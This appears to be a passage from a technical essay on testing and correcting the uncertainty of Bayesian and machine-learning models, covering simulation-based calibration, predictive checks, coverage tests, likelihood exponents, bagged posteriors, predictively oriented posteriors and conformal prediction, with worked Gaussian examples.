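Simulation-based calibration tests software by checking that credible intervals have exact coverage when the true parameters come from the prior. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give the procedure:

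1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with that value.
3. Run the program on the simulated data and take, say, 100 draws from the posterior it computes.
4. Count the draws that lie below the value from step 1. This count is the value's rank.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the computed posterior is exact, the true value and the 100 draws come from the same distribution, so every rank from 0 to 100 is equally likely and the histogram is flat. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value is too often above or below most of the draws, and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle.

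One simulation isn't enough to show whether a program computes the variance correctly. For example, a program might estimate an unknown mean from a single observation, with prior and noise variances of 1. If the true mean is 0 and the observation happens to be 3, the correct posterior has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71, so its 95% interval just misses the true mean. A faulty program that used 10 for both variances would give the same posterior mean with a standard deviation of 2.24, and its interval would contain the true mean.

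Talts and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 simulated datasets from a simple linear regression. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo passed, but an automatic form of variational inference gave badly wrong posteriors for the slope. They also tested a fast approximation for mapping HIV in Kenya and found it slightly biased. They considered the approximation accurate enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for a country with a prevalence of 0.1%.

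The test misses some errors if it ranks only parameters. A program that ignores the data and returns the prior as its posterior will pass, because the true value and the draws still come from the same distribution. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) catches this error by also ranking the values by the likelihood they give to the simulated data. Those data were generated from the true value, so it tends to fit them better than a random draw from the prior does. In the one-observation model, the true value fits better than a prior draw 70% of the time, and better than a draw from the correct posterior 50% of the time.

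Errors can also cancel, because the test averages over the prior. A program that puts the posterior too high for some datasets and too low for others might still produce a flat histogram. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, therefore test the program close to the real data. They draw a parameter value from the posterior for the real data, simulate further data from it, and rank the value within a new posterior based on both datasets. In a model of 50 groups with five observations each, this test revealed an error that the ordinary test had missed even with many repetitions. In another case, the ordinary test found errors that did not occur near the real data.

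A wrong model can pass both versions. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve would pass, because the simulated data come from straight lines. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) describes a variation where the tester simulates data from one model and fits another. If the simulated noise has variance 4 and the fitted model assumes 1, about a third of the ranks fall in the outermost 5% when there are plenty of data. This variation measures the effect of an error the tester has thought of, but it can't show whether the real data contain that error.

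### Comparing simulated data with real data

Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks. The modeller can choose a statistic, such as the largest value, and compute a p-value, the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real dataset's. A p-value near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like the real data in that respect.

The check is lenient because it uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it. The earlier Gaussian model, for example, assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. If it is fitted to 100 observations and the statistic is the average, the model can't fail. Its simulated averages are centred on the observed average, so half of them are larger and the p-value is 0.5 for any dataset. If the statistic is the sample variance, the simulated values are around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14, while the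 observed value is about 4, so the p-value is practically zero. The sample variance reveals the error because the modeller fixed the variance in advance, whereas fitting adjusts the mean to match the data.

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, show that in large samples the p-value for the average approaches 0.5 even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that averaging doesn't reduce the scatter. They also fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 observations. With a very wide prior, the model overfitted badly, but the p-value for the size of the residuals stayed close to 0.5. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) also argues that checks can miss wrong models because they use the same data to fit and check the model.

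Intermediate p-values are also hard to interpret. If a correct model nearly always gives a value very close to 0.5, 0.4 could be a bad sign. Moran and colleagues tried two published corrections that spread a correct model's p-values evenly between 0 and 1, but neither detected the overfitting.

Their own method fits the model to one part of the data and compares its simulations with the rest. It rejected the overfitted regressions, and its p-values were spread roughly evenly when the prior was narrow enough. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) also describes such held-out checks as calibrated under standard conditions. However, splitting the data leaves less for both fitting and testing, so small errors are harder to detect.

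The choice of statistic still matters with held-out data. In the Gaussian example, checking the held-out average at the 5% level would reject the model only a third of the time, however large the sample. Checking the sample variance would reject it almost every time with 100 observations.

*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a failed check could result from either inaccurate inference or a wrong simulator. Testing the computation first is therefore sensible.

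Predictive checks can also test methods that get a posterior by simulating future observations, as in the coin example for language models. Frazier and Wang (2026) show in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* that the resulting credible sets can have coverage of 100% or close to zero, depending on how well the simulated observations match real ones. They propose a predictive check for whether a given method is reliable.

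### Coverage on held-out data

The simplest test of predictive intervals is to count how often they contain held-out outcomes. With $n$ independent test points and true coverage $c$, the standard error of the observed coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

For 95% intervals and 100 test points, the standard error of the observed coverage is 2.2 percentage points. The wrong Gaussian model has 67% coverage, which is almost 13 standard errors too low and would be obvious. But if the observed coverage is 91%, the intervals may be fine, since intervals with a true coverage of 95% have an observed coverage of 91% or lower about 6% of the time.

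Detecting a small shortfall requires a much larger test set. With 1,000 test points, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so a shortfall of four percentage points is clear. A shortfall of one percentage point reaches two standard errors at about 1,900 test points.

The log score takes into account how far each miss was from the interval, which coverage ignores. A log loss is hard to judge by itself because the best achievable value depends on the noise, but a tester can compare it with the expected loss, which is the average loss the model would have if its own predictions were right. For Gaussian predictions with variance 1, the expected loss is 1.42. If the errors have variance 4, the average loss is 2.92. With 100 test points the difference is 21 standard errors, so this test is more sensitive than counting hits. It can also detect predictions with too much variance, because their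 average loss is lower than the expected loss.

### The probability integral transform

The coverage of a 95% interval depends only on its two endpoints. To test the whole predictive distribution, statisticians use the probability integral transform, which is the predictive probability of a value at or below the actual outcome. If the predictions are calibrated, the transform values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As with ranks, a U-shaped histogram means the predictions are too narrow. For the wrong Gaussian model, 52% of the values would fall in the lowest and highest tenths, instead of 20%.

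When data are scarce, modellers may not want to hold any back for testing. They can instead use leave-one-out prediction, which predicts each observation from a model fitted to all the others. Rather than refit the model each time, software usually reweights draws from the full posterior. If modellers test predictions on the same data they used for fitting, each observation pulls its own prediction towards it, so the transform values gather around 1/2.

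Any two leave-one-out predictions rely on almost the same data, so their transform values are not independent. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show that this makes the values more evenly spread than independent ones would be, especially if the model is complex for the amount of data. Standard tests of evenness assume independence, so they reject too rarely. Tesso and Vehtari simulated 5,000 datasets in each of six settings and fitted an adequate model. At the 5% level, the widely used Kolmogorov–Smirnov test should have rejected the model 5% of the time, but it did so at most 0.2% of the time. A test that rejects this rarely will also miss many wrong models.

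One of the new tests rejected between 4.7% and 5.2% of the time in all six settings, and was much better at detecting outcomes with heavier tails than the model's. But none of the tests was good at detecting lighter tails, and the new ones had almost no power against them. This is because the new test turns each transform value $u$ into a p-value of $2\min(u, 1-u)$, which is small only if the outcome is in a tail of its prediction. If too few outcomes fall in the tails, there are few small p-values and the test doesn't reject. A modeller who suspects that the variance is too large should use another test, such as the log-loss comparison.

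### Scale and ranking

A variance can be right on average and still be useless for deciding which predictions to trust, as with the straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose half of a model's predictions are easy, with an error variance of 1, and the other half are hard, with an error variance of 9. The table compares four sets of predicted variances, assuming Gaussian errors. For the last column, a user rejects the half of the predictions with the highest predicted variance, or a random half if the variances are all equal.

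| Predicted variance, easy and hard | Mean squared error ÷ mean predicted variance | 95% interval coverage, easy | 95% interval coverage, hard | Mean squared error after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 100% | 86% | 5 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 10 | 46% | 46% | 1 |
| 9 and 1 | 1 | 100% | 49% | 9 |

The variances of 0.1 and 0.9 are ten times too small but rank the predictions correctly, and multiplying them by ten makes them correct. No single multiplier can correct the constant variance or the reversed one, although both have the correct average. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) notes that a uniform rescaling can always correct the average. In one of its examples, the ratio of squared error to predicted variance averaged 0.31, so the variances needed to shrink by about two thirds.

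An error–variance plot can reveal problems with both the scale and the ranking of predicted variances. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) describes how to make one. The tester sorts predictions into bins by predicted variance, then plots each bin's root mean squared error against the square root of its mean predicted variance. If the variances are right, the points lie on the diagonal. If the variances are too small by a constant factor, the points lie on a steeper line through the origin. If the ranking is reversed, the points slope downwards.

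The same paper summarises the plot by dividing the gap between actual and predicted error in each bin by the predicted error, then averaging across the bins. A constant variance of 5 would score perfectly on this measure, so the paper also reports how much the predicted standard deviations vary. Large outliers can distort these averages, and *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) warns that heavy tails make calibration statistics less reliable.

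A rejection curve tests only how well the variance ranks predictions by their error. The tester removes the most uncertain predictions a few at a time and plots the error of those that remain. If the error falls steadily, the predictions with high variance tend to be the bad ones. Multiplying all the variances by the same positive number leaves the curve unchanged because the ranking stays the same. The curve also depends on the task. If all the predictions are equally hard, rejecting some of them can't reduce the error, even when the variances are perfect.

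Hofman and colleagues measured rejection curves for ImageNet classifiers, using total uncertainty to decide which images to reject. A single network was highly competitive with methods that represent parameter uncertainty, but a deep ensemble was better at detecting unfamiliar images. A good rejection curve on familiar images is therefore weak evidence that a method will detect unfamiliar ones.

### Coverage by subgroup

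Users often want to know whether the variance is right for a particular kind of case, such as elderly patients or expensive flats. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes two properties that a variance can lack even when it is right on average. A variance is consistent if it matches the average squared error among predictions with the same predicted variance, and adaptive if it does so among cases with the same input features.

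Consistency and adaptivity don't guarantee each other. The constant variance of 5 is consistent, because the squared error over all the predictions averages 5. But it isn't adaptive if an input feature separates the easy cases from the hard ones, because coverage is then 100% for the easy cases and 86% for the hard ones. Now suppose every error has variance 5 and a coin toss sets each predicted variance to 1 or 9. The predicted variance is adaptive, because it averages 5 in every subgroup of inputs, but it isn't consistent, because the errors still have variance 5 where the predicted variance is 1.

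These problems also occur with real data. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) examined a Gaussian process on several datasets. After correction, its variances were fairly well calibrated on average but inconsistent on every dataset. A ridge regression in the same study underestimated uncertainty in some ranges and overestimated it in others, so the errors partly cancelled in the average.

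Testing many subgroups makes sampling error worse. If 1,000 test points fall into ten equal groups, the standard error within each group is again 2.2 points. Even if the true coverage is 95% in every group, there is a 48% chance that at least one will have observed coverage of 91% or lower. A tester who finds one group with low coverage among ten should check it on new data before concluding that the variance is wrong there.

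### Inputs missing from the test set

Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so inputs missing from one are also missing from the other. In the regression where $z$, the second input, was always zero, the three modellers with different priors had predictive variances from 1.11 to 901 at $z = 3$. If $z$ is also zero throughout the test set, all three will get exactly the same coverage, log score and rejection curve, however large the test set is.

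A random test set may contain too few rare inputs to test the predictive variance on them. If one case in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, a test set of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. A test set of 3,000 would contain about three, which is too few to estimate coverage for cases of that kind. A test set may also fail to reveal errors it shares with the training data, such as a calibration error in an instrument used to collect both.

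Testers can add unusual inputs, as researchers do with blurred photographs and images from other datasets, but the results apply only to the kinds of input they include. This is especially a problem for reward models, because the language model being trained may produce answers unlike any in the test set.

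## Ways of correcting the variance of a wrong model

When tests show that a model's variance is wrong, the modeller can correct the uncertainty about the parameters or the uncertainty about new outcomes. Many published methods correct only the first. The earlier Gaussian model, for example, assumes variance 1 when the true variance is 4. With $n$ observations and a flat prior, the posterior variance of the unknown mean $\theta$ is $1/n$ when it should be $4/n$, and the predictive variance is about 1 when it should be about 4. The 95% intervals for $\theta$ and for a new outcome both have 67% coverage.

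### Choosing the likelihood exponent

In this example, raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ divides the posterior variance by $\eta$, so an exponent of 1/4 gives the correct $4/n$. For any model with one parameter, the right exponent in large samples is $H/J$, the curvature of the log-likelihood divided by the variance of its slope. The modeller has to estimate this ratio from the data. Published rules for choosing the exponent were designed for different purposes.

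Jewson lists several ways to correct the variance. Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior to the Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly gives the observations random weights and re-estimates $\theta$. The estimates have a variance of about $4/n$, so the matching exponent is 1/4. Syring and Martin look for the exponent whose credible intervals have the stated coverage over repeated samples, which is again 1/4. They imitate repeated sampling by resampling the real data, and *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) notes that this takes a lot of computation, even in simple problems. For example, trying ten exponents on 100 resampled datasets means fitting the model 1,000 times.

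Other rules give different answers because they aren't designed for coverage. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* describes one by Holmes and Walker, who match the information gained from an observation. They measure the gain by how much the update changes the slope of the log density, squared and averaged over the prior. An exponent $\eta$ multiplies this gain by $\eta^2$. They choose $\eta$ so that the expected gain from real data equals the gain that ordinary Bayes would expect if the model were right. If the prior for $\theta$ is centred on the true mean with variance $\tau^2$, the expected squared slope is $4 + \tau^2$ for real data and $1 + \tau^2$ under the model, so

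$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \tau^2}{4 + \tau^2}}$$

The rule gives an exponent of 0.63 for a prior variance of 1 and 0.99 for a prior variance of 100. The large-sample coverage is 78% in the first case and 68% in the second, so the rule falls short of 95% and depends on the prior. SafeBayes would leave the exponent at 1, because with a flat prior a wider posterior only raises the average loss of the individual parameter values.

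With several parameters, even the best exponent may not correct the posterior covariance. The posterior covariance is about $H^{-1}/(\eta n)$ and the sandwich covariance is $H^{-1}JH^{-1}/n$, so they are equal only if $J = H/\eta$, which requires the model to be wrong by the same factor in every direction. For example, if a model with two unknown means assumes variance 1 for both kinds of observation, but the true variances are 4 and 1/4, no single $\eta$ satisfies this condition.

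| Exponent | Coverage, mean with true variance 4 | Coverage, mean with true variance 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 99.99% |
| 4 | 38% | 95% |

An exponent also can't change the correlations in the posterior. If the model wrongly treats the errors in the two kinds of observation as independent, the posterior correlation between the means is zero for every exponent.

### Adjusting the covariance directly

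A modeller can instead change the shape of the log-likelihood so that the posterior has the sandwich covariance. Jewson describes two ways of doing this. Giummolè and colleagues adjust the curvature. In the Gaussian example, this means halving the distance between $\theta$ and its estimate before computing the log-likelihood, which divides the curvature by four.

Frazier and colleagues discard the log-likelihood and keep only its slope. Write $g(w)$ for the total slope at parameter $w$ and $\hat J$ for an estimate of the variance of one observation's slope. They replace the log-likelihood with

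$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\, g(w)^\top (n\hat J)^{-1} g(w)$$

Near the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat w$, the slope is about $nH(\hat w - w)$. Substituting this gives $-\tfrac{n}{2}(\hat w - w)^\top H \hat J^{-1} H (\hat w - w)$, which is, up to a constant, the log density of a Gaussian with covariance $H^{-1}\hat J H^{-1}/n$. In the example, the slope is $n(\bar y - \theta)$ and $\hat J$ is the sample variance, about 4, so the posterior variance is about $4/n$. With two means, $\hat J$ has a separate entry for each, so both intervals get the right width.

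$J$ is hard to estimate. With 100 parameters it has 5,050 distinct entries, and the estimate has no inverse when there are fewer observations than parameters. Direct adjustment therefore suits models with few parameters and plenty of data, and is hard to apply to a neural network.

### Bagged posteriors

Bagging widens the posterior without requiring anyone to compute $H$ or $J$. Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, develop the theory of a method called BayesBag, which biologists first used on evolutionary trees. It has three steps:

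1. Draw $M$ observations at random from the $n$ real ones, with replacement.
2. Compute the ordinary posterior for this resampled dataset.
3. Repeat 50 to 100 times, and average the posteriors.

By the law of total variance, the variance of the averaged posterior is the average posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior means. In the Gaussian example, these two terms are $1/M$ and about $4/M$. With $M = n$, the total is $5/n$, slightly more than the correct $4/n$, and a 95% interval for the mean has 97% coverage. If the true variance were 1, as the model assumes, bagging would give $2/n$ instead of the correct $1/n$, making the interval about 40% too wide.

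Huggins and Miller also show how to choose $M$ to remove the excess. If the ordinary posterior variance is $v$ and the bagged variance with $M = n$ is $v^*$, the right size in large samples is

$$M = \frac{v^*}{v^* - v}\, n$$

Here $M = 5n/(5-1) = 1.25n$, which gives a variance of $5/(1.25n) = 4/n$. A correct model would give $M = 2n$, so a much smaller $M$ is a sign of overconfidence. In Huggins and Miller's simulated regressions, an index based on this comparison detected both wrong likelihoods and badly chosen priors. But a single $M$ can't suit every parameter. In the example with two means, the right sizes are $1.25n$ and $5n$. They recommend using the smallest, which leaves the second mean with four times its correct variance.

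Bagging resamples the observations as if they were independent, so it doesn't account for an error they share. In the earlier example of 100 readings from one instrument, bagging raises the posterior variance from 0.01 to only 0.019, while the correct variance is 0.109. Coverage rises from 45% to only 59%.

Computing 50 to 100 posteriors is also slow if each one needs a long sampling run. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) replaces each posterior with a mean-field approximation. The bagged result includes correlations even though none of the approximations does, because the posterior means of correlated parameters move together from one resampled dataset to the next. In the earlier example of two weights with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, mean-field inference gave each weight a variance of 0.19 and no covariance. Bagging with $M = n$ in a correct model gives each weight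 a variance of 1.19 and the exact covariance of 0.9. The paper suggests halving the variances in that case, but this would give about 0.6, whereas subtracting the mean-field variance of 0.19 gives the correct value of 1.

Simulating future observations to get a posterior doesn't avoid the problem, because Frazier and Wang prove that the posterior's spread depends entirely on the simulation rule. In the Gaussian example, drawing each new value from a Gaussian with variance 1 around the running average again gives a posterior variance of about $1/n$. The posterior variance is $4/n$ only if the modeller has already corrected the variance in the rule.

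### Why the predictions stay overconfident

All these corrections change the parameter variance, which is a small part of the predictive variance when there is plenty of data.

| Method | Variance of $\theta$ | Coverage, interval for the mean | Predictive variance | Coverage, predictive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 0.01 | 67% | 1.01 | 67% |
| Exponent 1/4, or sandwich covariance | 0.04 | 95% | 1.04 | 68% |
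| Bagging, $M = n$ | 0.05 | 97% | 1.05 | 68% |

Each method still predicts by averaging Gaussians of variance 1 whose centres are close together, so the predictive variance can't be much above 1. With more data, the correction helps prediction even less, because the parameter variance shrinks towards zero. However, Huggins and Miller found that bagging improved predictions from wrong models in their experiments. Bagging can do this when resampling changes the fitted parameters a lot, as it can in a regression with many weakly determined coefficients.

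An exponent can correct the predictions if the modeller chooses it for that purpose. Carmona and Nicholls, for example, choose theirs by estimating predictive performance. In the Gaussian example, the exponent with the best expected log score is $1/(3n + 4)$, or 1/304 for 100 observations. The posterior variance of $\theta$ is then 3.04, and 95% predictive intervals have the correct coverage. However, the 95% interval for the mean is ±3.4 when it should be ±0.39. If the prior were Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 instead of flat, this small exponent would also pull the posterior mean to about a quarter of $\bar y$, which would put the predictions off-centre.

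### Richer models and discrepancy terms

The most direct remedy is to put the missing feature into the model. If the modeller in the example estimates the noise variance, the estimate approaches 4 and both kinds of interval get 95% coverage. This also works if the true variance is 1/4. A modeller who expects outliers can replace the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution such as Student's $t$. However, Jewson cites a case where the $t$ distribution's tails weren't heavy enough for the regression to ignore outliers.

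This remedy requires the modeller to know what is missing. For the straight line fitted to $y = x^2$, adding $x^2$ as an input would correct the predictions everywhere, but estimating the noise variance isn't enough. Jewson also warns against losing the structure and interpretability of a simple model when making it more flexible.

If a scientist can't say what is missing, a discrepancy term can stand in for it. In the standard version, from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), the model becomes

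$$y = f(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $f$ is the scientific model and $\delta$ is an unknown function with a Gaussian process prior. For the straight line, $\delta$ can learn the curvature between 0 and 1, so predictions there become accurate. Far from the data, it returns to its prior. If that prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the model will still be more than six units too low at $x = 3$, with a 95% interval of about ±2. The discrepancy term makes the interval much wider than before, but its width now depends on how large an error the scientist thought possible.

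The data may also be unable to separate $\delta$ from the parameters. Suppose an instrument measures $\theta$ with a constant calibration error $\delta$, and $\theta$ and $\delta$ have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The readings determine only $\theta + \delta$, so the posterior variance of $\theta$ never falls below 1/2, however many readings there are. This remaining uncertainty about $\theta$ is real, but its size comes from the prior. It does not affect predictions of further readings from the same instrument, because they depend only on the sum.

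### Stacking

Stacking corrects predictions by combining several models that are all wrong. The modeller uses each model to predict every observation from the other observations, then chooses the model weights that maximise the log score of the combined prediction. Ordinary Bayesian averaging instead weights each model by its posterior probability.

In the coin example, Bayesian averaging settles on 0.8 when the true chance of heads is 0.7. With plenty of data, stacking gives a weight of about 1/3 to 0.5 and 2/3 to 0.8, which predicts 0.7. These weights are only the proportions in which to mix the two predictions, not the probabilities that either value is true or fits best.

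The result of stacking depends on the list of models. If the list contains only the Gaussian model with variance 1, stacking has nothing to combine and leaves the predictive variance at about 1. Stacking also needs each model's predictions for observations it wasn't fitted to, which requires fitting the models repeatedly or approximating the repeated fits. A mixture with a good log score can still have a poor mean, as in the regression of Grünwald and van Ommen.

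### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie and colleagues apply the same idea to every parameter value of a single model. With the log score, the predictively oriented posterior is the distribution $Q$ over parameters that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \log \int p(y_i \mid \theta)\, dQ(\theta) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the prior. Ordinary Bayes minimises the same expression with the logarithm inside the integral. As data accumulate, the penalty becomes unimportant, and the predictively oriented posterior approaches the mixture whose prediction is closest to the truth.

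In the Gaussian example, that mixture spreads $\theta$ around the true mean with variance 3, which is exactly the missing predictive variance. McLatchie and colleagues call this convex recovery. They prove that when convex recovery is possible and their other conditions hold, the coverage of predictive intervals based on the log score approaches the stated level.

If the true variance is 1/4, the method can't help. Spreading $\theta$ can only add to the model's variance of 1, so the best choice is no spread, and the 95% interval still has 99.99% coverage. McLatchie and colleagues call a model trivially misspecified when no mixture of its parameter values predicts better than the best single one. A mixture can only partly correct the straight line fitted to $y = x^2$. Its variance can be larger at some inputs than at others, but its mean is still a straight line, so its prediction would still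 be far too low at $x = 3$.

The spread of $\theta$ also means something different from a Bayesian posterior variance. Under the usual split of the predictive variance, 3 of the 4 units would count as parameter variance, although more data will never reduce them and the mean may be known almost exactly. Predictions of several outcomes also need a new draw of $\theta$ for each one. The average of 100 new observations then has the correct variance of 0.04 around the true mean, whereas using the same $\theta$ for all 100 would give a variance of about 3.

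McLatchie and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real data. In one simulation, each input is a pair of numbers. The label is always 0 if the first number is negative and the second positive, always 1 if the first is positive and the second negative, and a coin toss otherwise. Logistic regression can draw only one boundary, and with 1,000 observations the Bayesian posterior concentrated on one that gave overconfident predictions where the labels were random. The predictively oriented posterior mixed two boundaries, one for each number. These give similar predictions where the label is certain but different ones where it is random, so averaging them gives probabilities close to the true ones.

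One comparison of Bayesian and predictively oriented methods used data on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars to predict redshift from brightness at different wavelengths. The real distribution had a longer tail than the regression model allowed, and the Bayesian intervals were overconfident at stated levels above 90%. The predictively oriented intervals had much better coverage, and the log score on held-out data was better too. The predictively oriented method also had a better log score on Boston house prices, although the theory assumes independent data and neighbouring districts aren't independent.

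A fourth example is harder to interpret. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 5,988 golf putts, with distance as the only input. The predictively oriented posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they suggest may reflect two groups of golfers. But the outcomes are binary and the data don't identify the golfer, so they can't distinguish two groups from one group whose success rate doesn't follow a logistic curve. Either explanation implies a single probability of success at each distance.

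The method takes much more computation than ordinary Bayes. The weight of each parameter value depends on all the others, so standard samplers don't apply. McLatchie and colleagues instead move a large set of parameter values at once, each influencing the rest. They say that simple versions are infeasible in high dimensions and that all of them need careful tuning.

Predictive variational inference, which Lai and Yao proposed in 2024, reduces the work by searching only a convenient family of distributions, such as Gaussians. This restriction does no harm in the running example, since the best $Q$ is Gaussian. The Gaussian family would do badly on the labels with two boundaries, because no single Gaussian has two separate peaks. McLatchie and colleagues also object to a version that penalises distance from the Bayesian posterior instead of the prior, because this reintroduces the objective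 of ordinary Bayes. If the two objectives are weighted equally in the Gaussian example, the predictive variance approaches 1.56 and coverage approaches 78%, partway between ordinary Bayes and the right answer.

*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) combines a variational method of this kind with discrepancy terms. It studies a simulated contaminant spreading through porous ground and puts the discrepancy terms inside the equations for the contaminant's movement, where physics restricts them. The combination gave better predictive uncertainty and less biased estimates of the physical parameters than standard inference did.

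### Comparing the two posteriors as a test

If the model is right, the ordinary and predictively oriented posteriors should lead to the same predictions in large samples. A persistent difference is therefore evidence that the model is wrong. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, turn this into a test:

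1. Compute both posteriors from the real data.
2. At each input, measure the distance between their predictive distributions, and average over the inputs.
3. Simulate many datasets from the model, with the parameters set to the Bayesian posterior mean, and repeat the first two steps on each.
4. Reject the model if the distance for the real data is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated distances.

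In simulated regressions, the real distance was far outside the simulated range when the model was wrong. The test became more powerful with more data and less powerful with more parameters. Liu and colleagues prove that it rejects a correct model at the stated rate for some regressions that are linear in their parameters. The proof doesn't cover Gaussian priors, and it needs a condition on how fast the two predictions approach each other, which they leave for future work.

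The third step takes too long for some scientific models, so Liu and colleagues also compared the two posteriors by eye. They simulated the travel times of seismic waves between 16 sensors and used 256 noisy measurements to map wave speed across 441 grid cells with each posterior. The two maps looked almost identical when the sensor positions were correct but clearly differed when they were wrong. In the second case, the Bayesian map was overconfident near the sensors, but in the centre its standard deviation was larger than the other map's. Producing both maps took only twice as much computation as producing the Bayesian map alone.

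The test can detect only errors that mixing parameter values would reduce. It would reject the Gaussian model when the true variance is 4 but miss a true variance of 1/4, because both predictions then have a variance close to 1. Checking the sample variance would detect both errors, but the modeller would have to think of doing it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the model as it is and rescales its intervals to match errors on data kept out of training. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, describe it for models that predict the forces on atoms. With 99 calibration points and a target of 95%, the split version works like this:

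1. Fit the model to the training data, so that it gives a prediction $m(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$ for any input.
2. For each calibration point, compute the score $|y_i - m(x_i)|/s(x_i)$.
3. Sort the 99 scores and call the 95th smallest $q$. The position is $(99 + 1) \times 0.95$, rounded up if necessary.
4. For a new input, use the interval $m(x) \pm q\,s(x)$.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, as long as the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If there are no ties, the new point's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The new outcome falls inside the interval exactly when its score is no larger than $q$, which happens when at most 94 calibration scores are smaller. Its rank is then 95 or lower, which has probability 95/100. Ties can only raise the coverage.

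In the Gaussian example, the model's standard deviation is about 1 and the real errors have a standard deviation of 2. Since 95% of these errors are below 3.92 in absolute value, $q$ is about 3.92 and the interval doubles from ±1.96 to ±3.92. Conformal prediction can also narrow an interval, which the predictively oriented posterior can't do here. The large-sample results for 95% predictive intervals are as follows.

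| Method | Interval and coverage, true variance 4 | Interval and coverage, true variance 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | ±1.96, 67% | ±1.96, 99.99% |
| Estimated noise variance | ±3.92, 95% | ±0.98, 95% |
| Predictively oriented posterior | ±3.92, 95% | ±1.96, 99.99% |
| Conformal prediction | ±3.92, 95% | ±0.98, 95% |

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 points, the coverage from one set has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The method also needs data that the modeller could otherwise have used for training, and it leaves the interval for $\theta$ as narrow as before.

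The guarantee fails under covariate shift because the new point no longer comes from the same source as the calibration points. Its score may tend to be larger than theirs, so its rank is no longer equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. Suppose the noise variance is 4 at the calibration inputs but 16 at all the new inputs. The interval of ±3.92 then has 67% coverage, the same as before the correction.

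Since $q$ multiplies every standard deviation, it can't change which predictions have the largest ones. The straight line fitted to $y = x^2$ already has the right average coverage within the training range, so conformal prediction changes almost nothing, and the intervals still miss the true values at the ends of the range and at $x = 3$.

A partial solution is to sort the inputs into classes and compute a separate $q$ for each, which guarantees coverage within every class. For a 95% interval, each class needs at least 19 calibration points. Ho and colleagues found that this improved their atomic models only modestly. They also trained a network to predict the multiplier from each atom's surroundings. They report a much stronger correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error, but this method doesn't guarantee coverage.

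Scaling noise variance and parameter variance separately can also change how inputs rank by total variance. Suppose one input has a noise variance of 2 and no parameter variance, and another has a noise variance of 1 and a parameter variance of 0.5. The first has the larger total, 2 against 1.5. If calibration multiplies the parameter variance by four and leaves the noise variance unchanged, the second total becomes 3 and the order reverses.

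*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) corrects the uncertainty of classifier ensembles with two numbers. One adjusts the confidence of every member, and the other adjusts how much the members disagree. Both are chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out data. On text classification, this lowered the log loss by up to 15% relative to other calibration methods, and an ensemble of five could outperform an ensemble of up to 50 with ordinary temperature scaling. But if the members nearly agree on all the held-out inputs, the second number has almost no effect there, so the held-out data can't be used to determine what it should be for unfamiliar inputs.

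### Updating in batches

Many of these corrections violate coherence, the requirement of Bissiri and colleagues that updating in batches should give the same posterior as updating on all the data at once. An exponent fixed in advance satisfies it, but an exponent estimated from the data usually doesn't. Suppose the first 50 observations in the Gaussian example have a sample variance of 3 and the next 50 have a sample variance of 5. Estimating the exponent separately for each batch gives exponents of 1/3 and 1/5 and a final posterior variance of 0.0375. Estimating it from all 100 observations gives an exponent of about 1/4 and a variance of 0.04.

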